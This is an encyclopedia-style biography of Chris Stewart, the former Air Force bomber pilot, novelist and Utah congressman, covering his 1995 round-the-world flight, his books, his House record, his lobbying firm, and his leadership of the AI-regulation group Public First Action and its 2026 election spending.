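# Chris Stewart: Air Force pilot, novelist, Utah congressman and AI safety advocate

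## Pilot, author and company owner, 1984 to 2012

Chris Stewart (born 15 July 1960) is an American politician, author and former Air Force pilot. He represented Utah's 2nd congressional district as a Republican from 2013 to 2023. Since 2025 he and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, have led Public First Action, which the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) described as the largest group campaigning for AI regulation.

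Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for non-profit advocacy groups, which generally don't have to disclose their donors. It works with three super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the super PAC that supports Republicans. Public First Action says it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has given it $40 million.

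Much of the dispute Public First Action has entered concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Another part concerns preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In this debate, that means proposals to stop states from regulating AI, which the group opposes unless they come with adequate federal safeguards. Stewart is the Republican in the group's leadership, and the group has put money into persuading his party. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, reported on its campaign to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives.

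Stewart entered politics at 51, after careers in the Air Force, publishing and consulting. He grew up on a dairy farm in Cache Valley, on the border of Utah and Idaho, and entered Utah State University in 1978. After a year he left to serve as a missionary in Texas for The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. He returned and earned a bachelor's degree in economics in 1984.

### The Air Force and Coronet Bat

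Stewart joined the Air Force after graduating and served for 14 years, until 1998. According to his official House biography, *Biography of Congressman Chris Stewart*, he was a Distinguished Graduate of both Officer Training School and pilot training. He first flew rescue helicopters and later flew jets, including the B-1B Lancer, a supersonic heavy bomber. In a 2023 interview with Utah Business, he called his service "the proudest thing I've ever done".

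His best-known flight was Coronet Bat, an Air Force mission in June 1995 in which two B-1Bs from Dyess Air Force Base in Abilene, Texas, flew around the world without landing. In the years after the 1991 Persian Gulf War, the Air Force had struggled to deploy bombers to the Middle East, and crews were practising raids of about 20 hours from bases in the United States. In The Hill's *Former bomber pilot now navigates corridors of power in Washington*, Stewart recalled that while preparing for one of these raids, he noticed that the route already covered about a third of the globe and thought they might as well keep going. He said he wanted to find out how such a long flight would affect the crews and the aircraft, and that the team considered a record only during the planning, when they looked up the existing time and saw that they could easily beat it.

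A speech in Congress that autumn supports his claim to the idea. Hansen (1995), in *Tribute to a Special Group of Dedicated Americans*, credited it to "Capt. Christopher Stewart, a native of Logan". According to the House biography, Stewart was also the mission's senior project officer. Hansen said dozens of people helped plan the mission, including a staff sergeant who coordinated hundreds of airspace issues along the route.

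*B-1B Record Flight Around the Earth* (Stenholm, 1995) describes the flight. The plan was to launch four bombers at 3 a.m. on 2 June, two of them as spares. The spares turned off as intended, one to Virginia and the other to the Azores. The other two bombers crossed the North Atlantic, passed through the Strait of Gibraltar and along the Mediterranean, and went south to the Indian Ocean. From there they flew north over the Pacific to the Aleutian Islands, then down past the American west coast and home to Texas.

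On the way, the crews dropped concrete-filled 500-pound practice bombs on three ranges: Pachino in Italy, Torishima near the Kadena base on Okinawa, and the Utah Test and Training Range. Each aircraft refuelled in the air six times. Storms over the Indian Ocean and near the Philippines forced detours that, by Hansen's account, added about 3,000 miles. The crews were so tired by the last refuelling that, Stewart told The Hill, "we were all over the sky". The aircraft landed a minute apart on the afternoon of 3 June.

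The average speed follows from the distance and the time. The aircraft covered 36,797.65 kilometres in 36 hours, 13 minutes and 36 seconds, or 36.227 hours:

36,797.65 km ÷ 36.227 h ≈ 1,016 km/h (about 631 mph)

The official speed agrees. *Douglas L. Raaberg (USA)*, from the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which ratifies world aviation records, lists it as 1,015.76 km/h. Published distances vary more. Hansen gave 22,814.5 miles, about 50 short of the distance used above. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 20,100 miles, which would mean an average of only 555 mph in ordinary miles. The figure is probably in nautical miles, which would bring the average much closer to the official speed.

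The FAI credits the record to Lieutenant Colonel Douglas Raaberg and the three other men aboard the lead aircraft, *Hellion*. Stewart flew in the second bomber, *Global Power*, with Captains Steve Adams, Kevin Houdek and Steve Reeves. He thought of the mission, helped to plan it and flew the whole route, but his name is not on the FAI's record. Many profiles of Stewart nonetheless suggest that he holds it, and The Hill credited him with three speed records from the flight. The FAI record for landplanes of any weight has since lapsed because the federation changed its rules, but the record for the B-1B's weight class still stands.

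The two crews shared the Mackay Trophy, which the National Aeronautic Association presents for the Air Force's most meritorious flight of the year. The citation and the politicians both emphasized the live bombing over three continents. Stenholm, a Texas congressman, ended his account by urging colleagues to fund the B-1B as "the centerpiece of American air power projection" at a time of tight budgets.

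Thirty years later, the flight helped Stewart explain what crews go through on long bombing missions. In June 2025, American B-2 bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on a mission that lasted about 36 hours. In *Former Utah congressman/Air Force pilot details bombing missions* (Beal-Cvetko, 2025), Stewart compared the crews' experience to spending 36 hours in the middle seat of an airliner, working the whole time.

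### Books

Stewart began writing while he was still in the Air Force. He had been reading techno-thrillers, novels with plots built around military hardware, and one summer he tried writing one. He finished two before he left the service, and told The Hill that he did not think he could make a living from writing until the second came out.

Stewart's first novel was *Shattered Bone*. Many accounts date it to 1998, probably because of an edition from October of that year, but Kirkus Reviews gives the publication date as 1 October 1997. The hero is a Ukrainian whom the Soviet Union plants in America at 18 under the name Richard Ammon. He becomes a US Air Force fighter pilot and confesses his secret to American intelligence. Eleven years after his arrival, the Soviet Union is gone, a new Russian leader is determined to restore it, and Ukraine calls on its forgotten agent to steal a B-1B. Ammon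 plays along with the White House's covert help, while associates of his treacherous companion hold his wife hostage. The title is the book's code for the unauthorised flight of a B-1B carrying nuclear weapons.

The Kirkus reviewer called the novel "an impressive debut". Publishers Weekly's review, *Shattered Bone*, was cooler, saying that Stewart wrote about flying "with grace and power" but that his prose was weaker on character and plot. Four more thrillers followed. *The Kill Box* opens with the killing of former president George Bush and sets the Air Force against Iraqi agents. By the third book, the reviewer in Publishers Weekly's *Books by Chris Stewart and Complete Book Reviews* placed him beside Tom Clancy. *The Fourth War* has a woman fighter pilot among its main characters, and the last of the five features a new American jet armed with a laser.

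*The Great and Terrible*, a six-novel series he completed in 2008, keeps the military plotting and adds religion. The first volume, *The Brothers*, begins in the pre-mortal world, where Latter-day Saints believe human spirits lived with God before birth. The later story is set in the last days before Christ's return. According to a 2012 Mother Jones article, its chief human villain is Drexel Danbert, a rich European émigré who serves Satan and manipulates politicians and the press. Danbert and a Saudi crown prince plot to turn opinion against the United States with a false report of a massacre by American troops. They eventually destroy the country's electrical systems with an electromagnetic pulse, and a small group of survivors must resist them.

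During his first campaign for Congress, opponents in both parties treated the series as a guide to his beliefs. Stewart replied that the books were "just novels" and that their one serious warning was about electromagnetic pulse, a danger that others had raised before him. That defence fits poorly with his 2009 comments about the series to a Latter-day Saint magazine, in which he said that the events of the last days could catch people unaware and that this was why believers listened to prophets and read scripture.

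With his brother Ted, a federal judge, Stewart also wrote two works of popular history. *Seven Miracles That Saved America* (2009) argues that God intervened to preserve the country when it might have failed. Its examples include Columbus's voyage, the battle of Midway and Ronald Reagan's survival after being shot in 1981. Stewart told The Hill that he did not mean miracles on the scale of the parting of the Red Sea, but that God "helped us preserve ourselves". The claim rests on faith, and readers who do not share it will see the same episodes as a mixture of luck and decisions that turned out well.

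*The Miracle of Freedom* (2011) widens the argument to world history. The brothers estimate that fewer than five per cent of all people who have ever lived have been free, and they trace that freedom to seven turning points, including the Greek defence against Persia, the Mongols' withdrawal from Europe and the Battle of Britain.

Glenn Beck, then one of the most popular conservative broadcasters in the United States, did much to sell the book. He interviewed Stewart on his radio programme and told listeners that it was "one of the best history books I've ever read". It climbed to No. 8 on Amazon's bestseller list the same day, according to LDS Living's *Glenn Beck endorses LDS author's book, sales soar*. It then reached No. 24 among hardcover non-fiction on the *New York Times* list, according to its publisher Shadow Mountain's *Miracle of Freedom hits NY Times list* (2011). Beck's imprint,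 Mercury Ink, later reissued *The Great and Terrible* as a series of e-books called *Wrath and Righteousness*. Beck said that Stewart had rewritten it for a mainstream audience, and that he had asked evangelical friends whether it still sounded too Mormon. Beck promoted the new edition in Utah in March 2012, during Stewart's campaign, on a trip that included a fundraiser.

Stewart's most widely known collaboration is *My Story*, Elizabeth Smart's memoir, which he co-wrote. It came out in October 2013, after he had entered Congress. A street preacher abducted Smart from her bedroom in Salt Lake City in 2002, when she was 14, and held her for nine months.

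Counts of his books range from 14 to 18. Mother Jones correctly counted 15 in 2012: five thrillers, six volumes of *The Great and Terrible*, two histories, the self-help book *Redefining Joy in the Last Days*, and *A Christmas Bell for Anya*, a story he wrote with his wife. *My Story* and a later novel, *Winter Sky*, bring the total to 17, which is also the number in one of his official biographies. Another version of the biography, which the website Honor365 (2018) reposted, has 18, but it is unclear what the extra title is.

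### The Shipley Group

Stewart also earned income outside writing. In 2000 he bought the Shipley Group, a consulting firm in Farmington, Utah, and he ran it as president and chief executive until his election. The company and his brother share the copyright in *The Miracle of Freedom*.

Shipley's main business came from the National Environmental Policy Act, which Richard Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead, and an agency that does this badly may be sued. The firm began advising on the act in 1979, soon after the government issued detailed regulations under it, and its consultants stress that a judge or a member of the public should be able to follow the finished study. By Stewart's time, the firm chiefly trained the federal employees who carry out these assessments. Most of the courses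 lasted one to three days. Utah State University gave academic credit for them, and students could combine them into a 12-credit graduate certificate.

A smaller division, Shipley Tactical, trained soldiers and police, and the firm also offered anti-terrorism training and corporate security advice. According to the House biography, which gives no figures, sales and profits grew "many times over" under Stewart.

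In the last week of December 2012, days before Stewart took his seat in Congress, he and his wife sold their majority stake in the company, which depended on federal contracts. The buyers were four younger employees led by the chief financial officer, James Muirbrook, who became chief executive. Canham (2013), in *New Utah congressman sells his consulting business*, put the price at $275,000. Stewart called that a discount, meant to spare the buyers a heavy debt, and gave "potential conflicts" as his reason for selling. "I've completely divested," he said. He had sold his own holding, but two of his brothers and a nephew still worked for the company, and his father-in-law kept a financial stake in it.

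## Ten years in Congress, 2013 to 2023

### The 2012 race

Utah gained a fourth House seat after the 2010 census. When the districts were redrawn, Jim Matheson, the Democrat who had held the 2nd district since 2001, chose to run in the new 4th, which left the 2nd without an incumbent. The Republican legislature's map of the 2nd joined part of Salt Lake County, where Democrats are strong, to all or part of 13 other counties. Stewart announced his candidacy on 6 December 2011 and campaigned heavily on the federal deficit. In a video the following February he warned that without difficult decisions the country "won't make it for another 10 years".

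Stewart won the Republican nomination over ten rivals at the state convention on 21 April 2012, where a candidate who won more than 60 per cent of the delegates avoided a primary. Shortly before the convention, delegates received an anonymous mailer attacking him. One rival, Milt Hanks, then told delegates in his speech that the other candidates had made a pact against Stewart. The candidates he accused suspected that the mailer and the speech were a set-up to win Stewart sympathy, and they later complained to the Federal Election Commission. Stewart kept the nomination, and a party inquiry found no proof of wrongdoing by any candidate, though it did not disprove the suspicion.

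Stewart led on every ballot. On the third he beat Dave Clark, a former speaker of the Utah House, by 511 votes to 319, 13 more than 60 per cent of the votes cast. He won the general election with 62.2 per cent of the vote to 33.5 per cent for Jay Seegmiller, a Democratic former state representative. Seegmiller carried the Salt Lake County portion of the district by 22 points, but Stewart won every other county and led by almost 55,000 votes in Davis and Washington counties combined.

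He won five more terms by margins of 17 to 28 points, according to Ballotpedia's *Chris Stewart (Utah)*. The narrowest was in 2018, a good year for Democrats nationally, when he beat Shireen Ghorbani by 56.1 per cent to 38.9. A poll in January 2020 put him only two points ahead of a Democratic challenger, with many voters undecided. That November he beat Kael Weston, a former State Department official, by 22 points.

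### Committees

Some of Stewart's committee assignments were shorter than they look in biographies, which often list them without dates. He started on Homeland Security, Natural Resources, and Science, Space, and Technology, as the Congressional Record's *Electing Members to Certain Standing Committees of the House of Representatives* (2013) shows. Two months later he became chairman of the Science Committee's environment subcommittee, an unusually quick promotion that Cedar City News reported in *Rep. Stewart named chairman of House Subcommittee on Environment* (2013). He probably held the post for less than a year. On 4 December 2013 the Republican Steering Committee approved him for Appropriations, according to the Office of Mark Amodei's *Amodei joins House Appropriations Committee* (2013), and by late 2014 that was his only committee.

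Stewart sat for years on the Appropriations subcommittee for the Interior Department and became its vice chair in 2017. The Appropriations Committee writes the annual bills that set how much each federal agency may spend and on what conditions, which gives its members leverage over agencies that most of their colleagues lack. The Interior Department matters in Utah because the federal government owns most of the state's land.

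He joined the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 2015. The committee oversees the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other intelligence agencies, and its members receive classified briefings that most of the House does not. In January 2017 he took over its Subcommittee on Department of Defense Intelligence and Overhead Architecture, which covers military intelligence and the satellites that serve it. GovInfo's *STEWART, CHRIS (a Representative from Utah)* records that in 2018 the House made him a conferee on H.R. 5515, the annual defence policy bill, to help settle the differences between the House and Senate versions.

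When Democrats took control of the House in 2019, Stewart became ranking member, or senior Republican, on the subcommittee for Strategic Technologies and Advanced Research. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Republicans Announce Subcommittee Ranking Members* (2019) lists the appointment, and he still used the title on the letterhead of a July 2021 letter to the House clerk. He also served on the Budget Committee for part of this period.

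Stewart joined the defence appropriations subcommittee, which writes the Pentagon's budget, late in his time in Congress. UtahPolicy's *Rep. Stewart appointed to Defense, Interior, and Foreign Operations subcommittees* credits the appointment to Kay Granger as chairwoman of the full committee, a post she took up in January 2023. From his appointment until he left Congress that September, he could learn about secret military programmes through one committee and vote on their funding through another.

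Stewart's biographies also mention the House China Task Force, which House Republicans set up in 2020 to develop policy towards Beijing. It was a party group rather than a House committee, so it isn't on official committee lists, and it had no power to issue subpoenas or approve spending.

### Legislation

Stewart's most lasting legislative work was on 988, the three-digit number for the US Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. He sponsored the 2018 law that had federal regulators study a short number for the existing hotline, which then used a ten-digit one. He and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, then introduced a House bill to designate 988 as the hotline's number. Congress passed the Senate's version in 2020, and the number went into service in July 2022.

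His EPA Science Advisory Board bill, H.R. 1422 of the 2013–14 Congress, divided the parties. The board is a panel of outside experts who review the science behind the Environmental Protection Agency's decisions. Stewart's bill would have done three main things:

- reserve at least a tenth of the seats for people from state, local or tribal governments;
- stop the exclusion of experts with ties to industry;
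- keep members out of discussions that cited their own work.

Democrats and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the bill would invite conflicts of interest and make it harder for scientists to advise the agency. The objection has some force. Under the second and third provisions, an expert employed by a regulated company could have joined a discussion that excluded an academic who had studied the chemical in question. The bill's supporters could argue that researchers are poor judges of their own papers, which would be a reason to limit both kinds of conflict. The bill did not become law. Stewart's wider record on the environment was conservative. In 2013 he rejected the view that human activity causes climate change, and the League of Conservation Voters gave him a lifetime score of 5 per cent.

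Stewart looked for a compromise on gay and transgender rights. He introduced the Fairness for All Act as a Republican answer to the Democrats' Equality Act. Both bills would have banned discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity in areas such as employment and housing, but Stewart's gave religious organisations broader exemptions. Neither became law. In July 2022 he was one of 47 House Republicans who voted to protect same-sex marriage in federal law.

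### Social media and AI

Stewart made his most direct attempt to regulate technology companies in his last year in Congress. On 2 February 2023 he introduced H.R. 821, the Social Media Child Protection Act, without co-sponsors. According to GovTrack Insider, he told Fox News Digital that the suicide of a family friend's 16-year-old daughter had inspired the bill. In IAPP's *Proposed US legislation bans children from social media platforms*, he compared it to existing limits on drinking, smoking and driving, and said, "We should protect them from the impacts of social media."

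The U.S. House of Representatives' *Social Media Child Protection Act* (2023) would have barred platforms from giving access to anyone under 16. Companies would have had to check the age of every user, adults included, through an official identity document or "another reasonable method". The bill defined access as opening an account, creating a profile, and making, sharing or viewing posts through one, so a child could still have looked at public posts without logging in.

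The Federal Trade Commission could have treated a platform's breach of the rules as an unfair or deceptive practice, state attorneys general could have sued for their residents, and the parents of an injured child could have sued for compensatory and punitive damages. The rules would have taken effect 90 days after enactment, and the text has no clause overriding state law. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and on 10 February to one of its subcommittees, the last action listed in ProPublica's *H.R.821* (2023).

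Stewart does not appear to have sponsored a bill on AI, and his smaller intelligence measures dealt with other dangers. On 16 July 2019 the House accepted two of his amendments by voice vote, one adding to the committees to be briefed on pandemics and the other aimed at foreign devices that intercept mobile phone calls, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor (2019).

The closest Stewart came to AI policy was a report on innovation in the intelligence agencies by the House Intelligence Committee's technology subcommittee. The full committee approved it by voice vote in October 2020. *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile* lists Stewart as the subcommittee's ranking member and Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, as its chairman. It describes a "Manhattan Project-like race" with America's adversaries in AI, quantum computing and biosynthesis, and warns that AI could one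 day direct thousands of tiny drones in attacks that would be almost impossible to stop. It estimates that China accounted for 26 per cent of the world's research and development spending, compared with 28 per cent for the United States.

Most of the recommendations are about winning that race: more money for basic research, faster software development, easier hiring and quicker security clearances. The last is about international norms. The subcommittee reasoned that a lead does not last, because technology always spreads, so security also depends on "rules, predictability and transparency" in how countries use these tools. The committee put recommendations from the report into that year's intelligence authorisation bill, according to the Office of Jim Himes (2020).

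It is hard to tell how much of this was Stewart's own view, because Himes led the study and signed its acknowledgements, and the report includes a separate section of minority views. But Stewart was the senior Republican on an 18-month inquiry that treated AI as a matter of national security, two years before the release of ChatGPT.

### Donald Trump

Stewart opposed Trump in the 2016 primaries and endorsed Senator Marco Rubio of Florida. At the University of Utah's Hinckley Institute of Politics, he compared Trump to Benito Mussolini and said of Trump's supporters, "I can't imagine what someone is thinking".

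After Trump became president, Stewart became one of his firmest defenders in the House. In 2019 Trump said he would be open to information about an opponent from a foreign government and might not tell the FBI. Stewart said that if it was credible, "it would be foolish not to take that information". Ellen Weintraub, the head of the Federal Election Commission, pointed out that campaigns cannot legally accept anything of value from foreigners.

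He took the same side over the investigation by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who examined Russian interference in the 2016 election. Stewart said that Mueller's report matched the House Intelligence Committee's own finding of "no collusion or conspiracy". Mueller had not established a conspiracy between the Trump campaign and Russia, but Stewart's statement left out the other half of the report, on obstruction of justice, in which Mueller expressly declined to exonerate the president. Stewart also accused former leaders of the FBI, the CIA and the Justice Department of "astounding" corruption, without giving evidence. When Mueller testified in July 2019, Stewart used his time to press him about leaks that he attributed to Mueller's office. Reporters who covered the investigation thought the office was an unlikely source.

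Stewart's seat on the Intelligence Committee then gave him a prominent role in Trump's first impeachment, which concerned Trump's dealings with Ukraine. At the hearings he criticised the process and the witnesses against Trump, and he called on the committee's Democratic chairman, Adam Schiff, to step aside from the inquiry. In his opening statement he used the words "the coup has started", apparently about the impeachment, and later declined to explain them. He voted against both articles of impeachment on 18 December 2019. Trump reportedly considered him for acting director of national intelligence before choosing Richard Grenell. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Stewart voted to reject Pennsylvania's electoral votes, but the objection failed by 138 to 282.

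FiveThirtyEight calculated that Stewart voted in line with Trump's position about 95 per cent of the time. That figure is weaker evidence of personal loyalty than it looks, because he already voted reliably with his party before Trump ran for president. Ballotpedia reports that he had voted with his party 97.8 per cent of the time as of June 2013 and 95.1 per cent as of September 2014, though this is a different measure from FiveThirtyEight's. His conduct over Mueller and impeachment is better evidence of how far he moved after 2016, because he chose to speak for Trump as well as vote with him.

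### Resignation and successor

On 31 May 2023, five months into his sixth term, Stewart announced that he would resign to help care for his wife, Evie, who had health problems. Utah's other three representatives, all Republicans, called him the "Dean of our delegation" in *Utah House Delegation Reacts to Stewart Announcement*, published by Burgess Owens' office. He left office on 15 September. The heading of Voteview's *STEWART, Chris (1960-)* extends his service to 2025, but the official congressional biography on the same page gives the correct date.

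Stewart left during a fight over government funding, leaving Republicans with 221 seats to the Democrats' 212. If every Democrat opposed a bill, Republicans could still pass it 217 to 216 with four of their own members voting against it. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Chris Stewart's exit might shift the dynamics in Congress* (2023), the former Utah congressman Jason Chaffetz played down the effect, noting that Stewart had given party leaders plenty of warning.

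Stewart endorsed Celeste Maloy, his legal counsel, to replace him. At the Republican convention in June she trailed Greg Hughes, a former speaker of the Utah House, on the first four ballots, then beat him on the fifth by 380 votes to 349. Some Republicans sued to remove her from the ballot because her Utah voter registration had lapsed while she lived in Virginia and worked for Stewart, but the suit failed. She won a three-way primary on 5 September with 38.8 per cent of the vote. On 21 November she won the seat with 57.1 per cent, against 33.6 per cent for the Democrat, state senator Kathleen Riebe.

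## From lobbying to an AI election group, 2023 to 2026

### Skyline Capitol

Stewart incorporated a lobbying firm, Skyline Capitol, in Delaware on 28 June 2023, four weeks after he announced his resignation from Congress and eleven weeks before he left office. The public learned of the firm just over 72 hours after his last day, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Chris Stewart isn’t leaving Washington yet, starts new lobbying firm*. Clay White, his former chief of staff, worked there too.

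Stewart announced a partnership with American Global Strategies, a consultancy co-founded by Robert O'Brien, Trump's former national security adviser. In KSL's *Chris Stewart announces partnership with Robert O'Brien in new government affairs firm*, O'Brien called Stewart's expertise on intelligence and appropriations "unmatched". Stewart said, "There's nothing in intelligence that I haven't been exposed to". He had resigned from Congress because of his wife's health, and he said the new work would let him stay in the field without being "gone all the time".

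For his first year out of office, Stewart could not lobby his former colleagues, but he could approach the White House and advise clients on dealing with Congress. In October 2023 he became chairman of the Utah Aerospace and Defense Association, a trade group. In KSL's *Former Rep. Chris Stewart to serve as chairman*, he named artificial intelligence, radar and drones among the industries in which Utah could compete.

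Skyline earned $1.16 million in 2024, $2.65 million in 2025 and nearly $5 million in total since 2023, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *How a former Utah congressman is profiting from Trump’s Iran war* (2026). By the article's yearly figures, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 together account for about two thirds of the total, so they don't support its claim that more than 80 per cent came after 2025.

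Most of the clients have an interest in military spending. Northrop Grumman, the country's third-largest defence contractor, hired Skyline three days after the first American troops died in the Iran war, and paid it $20,000 in March 2026 for work on space, missile defence and other security programmes. A smaller client, Artis, sells Iron Curtain, a system that stops rocket-propelled grenades. Skyline registered to lobby for Artis on "congressionally directed defense funding", money that members of Congress direct to particular projects through bills from Stewart's old committee, Appropriations.

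The firm has also earned more than $2 million from foreign governments. The first was Taiwan, for which Skyline helped arrange a reception at the 2024 Republican convention. Skyline also offered in its contract to introduce Taiwanese officials to people who would influence the party platform. The platform then left Taiwan out for the first time since 1980. Turkey, Azerbaijan and Rwanda later became clients. In 2024 the State Department noted "credible reports" of human rights abuses in all three, and Azerbaijan and Rwanda have been accused of war crimes. Stewart said Skyline hoped to help its clients "keep the peace agreement on track" and understand what the American government needed to see from them.

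Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute, who studies the influence of money on defence and foreign policy, told the Tribune that the firm had grown because Trump was back in the White House. The timing fits, but the end of Stewart's ban on lobbying Congress in September 2024 may also have contributed, since 2025 was the first full year in which he could approach his former colleagues on behalf of clients. Stewart said he would "rather be working with Republican majorities", but that it made less difference than he had expected.

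Freeman's other criticism, which would apply under any president, is that former members of the Appropriations Committee can help steer money to their clients, and that former members of the Intelligence Committee know things that almost no other Americans do. Stewart replied that the committee assignments helped him mostly because he had built his expertise there, and he called lobbying "a natural extension" of his work in Congress. He also said that the military buys equipment at an "absurdly slow" pace, and that connecting young Utah companies with decision-makers could speed it up.

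### The America First Policy Institute

On 15 October 2025, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, named Stewart chair of its new AI and Emerging Technology team, his first formal post in AI policy. In the institute's announcement, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), he said its approach took "inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan". His colleagues included Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI. It is unclear whether Stewart still chairs the team.

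### How Public First Action works

The next month Stewart and Carson announced Public First, the group now known as Public First Action. They meant it as a counterweight to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Leading the Future favours lighter regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state law. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors.

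Stewart traced his own interest in AI to his work on the House Intelligence Committee. He told the Deseret News that he understood the importance of beating China in AI, but that he had seen the risks through the committee's role in approving Project Maven, which brought AI into military intelligence.

Money reaches a campaign advertisement in several steps:

1. A company or a person gives to Public First Action, usually without public disclosure.
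2. Public First Action passes some of its money to Stewart's super PAC, Defending Our Values, or to Jobs and Democracy, the Democratic one that Carson leads. A third super PAC, the bipartisan Public First, collects money from named donors and sends much of it to the other two.
3. Each super PAC reports its donors and its spending to the Federal Election Commission. When money has come through the non-profit, the report names Public First Action and not the original donor.
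4. The super PAC buys advertising and other campaign material. These are independent expenditures, meaning that an outside group spends the money for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign.

Stewart's PAC depends almost entirely on the non-profit. It had raised $8.41 million by 30 September 2026, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and $7.94 million of that came from Public First Action:

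$7.94 million ÷ $8.41 million ≈ 94 per cent

The largest individual donor was Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, who gave $100,000. Todor Markov, who works on AI at Meta, gave $50,000. Both gifts are public, but the filings do not show whose money makes up the 94 per cent.

The founders originally aimed to raise $50 million. Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million on 12 February 2026, and in April Carson said that the non-profit had more than $50 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. It had raised $80 million by 30 June, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Axios reported that Anthropic had given nothing more by then, so about $60 million had come from other donors. On 17 July the group announced its $15 million conservative project, and four days later Anthropic gave another $20 million.

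In its July announcement, Anthropic said that both its gifts to Public First Action were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence the election of any candidate. Many people had thought the first gift was meant to support candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described it that way, and Anthropic's February announcement had not spelled out the restriction. Even with the restriction, if Anthropic's money pays for policy campaigns, Public First Action can spend more of its other money on elections.

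Anthropic's staff can give to the super PACs themselves. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). That PAC sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter, Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

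The group has sometimes supported candidates through other people's PACs. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* criticised it for channelling support for Manny Rutinel, a Democratic candidate in Colorado, through the Latino Victory Fund. The group may have had practical reasons, since the district is about 40 per cent Latino and organisations like the fund can be better at getting voters to the polls. The group had also backed Scott Wiener, a California Democrat, through someone else's PAC, but the public knew about that well before election day. Neither case involved Stewart's PAC.

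Public First Action planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations*. Stewart said that his PAC interviews candidates about AI legislation before endorsing them. Anthropic (2026) listed the priorities that the group looks for in politicians:

- transparency from the companies that build frontier models;
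- federal rules on AI, and no preemption unless Congress passes stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- regulation aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

A candidate can hold all of these positions and still disagree with Stewart or Carson about nearly everything else. This allows the two men to run PACs for opposing parties, but it also means the candidates they back may decide which party controls Congress.

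### The Maloy primary

In June 2026 Stewart's PAC spent heavily on Celeste Maloy, his former legal counsel and his successor in the House. Phil Lyman, a former state lawmaker, was challenging her for the Republican nomination in Utah's 3rd District. She had narrowly beaten him among delegates at the party's April convention.

Defending Our Values spent nearly $880,000 on advertisements for Maloy in a single week early that month, and eventually spent $998,739 on her in total. At the time, the PAC had spent more on only one other candidate, Carlos De La Cruz, who was running for the House in Texas. By mid-June Maloy's own campaign had $256,000 left and Lyman's had $7,700, together less than a third of what the PAC had spent in that one week.

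Lyman presented the money as proof that Maloy was helping Anthropic shape the rules for its own industry. He said she should have mentioned the PAC when she spoke in favour of AI data centres at a debate on 1 June. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he told the Deseret News. Maloy replied that her campaign could not coordinate with outside groups and was focused on talking to voters about her conservative record. Stewart said the PAC had interviewed her like any other candidate. The PAC takes no position on data centres.

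The law supports Maloy's reply, but it doesn't fully answer Lyman, whose complaint was about gratitude and influence. Maloy was also plainly the closer match on the issue the PAC cares about most. At a 16 June debate covered by Deseret News (2026), she said she had "worked hard" against White House proposals to restrict state regulation of AI. Lyman warned that cumbersome rules could destroy the free market in AI, and that talk of a race with China was a pretext for surveillance. Maloy's views could explain why the PAC backed her, but they don't rule out that her history with Stewart affected how much it spent.

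The link to Anthropic also came at an awkward time for a Republican. Days before the debate, the company had suspended two of its models after the Trump administration ordered it to stop foreigners from using them.

Lyman also had outside help. On 15 June a group called Keeping America Strong spent $300,000 on mail, radio and digital advertisements against Maloy. Its website featured a deepfake video of her made entirely with AI. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, reserved $450,000 of television time for Ben McAdams, a former congressman running in Utah's 1st District.

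Defending Our Values filed its pre-primary report on 11 June, twelve days before the vote, but it did not have to name the non-profit's donors.

### The November elections

Stewart's candidates did badly in the general election. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists four Republicans backed by the Public First network who lost and one who won:

| Candidate | Race | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Texas, 35th District | Lost |
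| Rhett Marques | Alabama, 2nd District | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Florida, 25th District | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Texas, 9th District | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Nebraska, Senate | Won |

Maloy is not among the five. De La Cruz won his primary with $1.49 million from Stewart's PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, but a Democrat won the seat in November.

The national result explains much of this. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and they took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Carson's side of the network, which had the same policy aims and much of the same funding, had winners in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. A candidate's party predicted the result better than support from Public First did.

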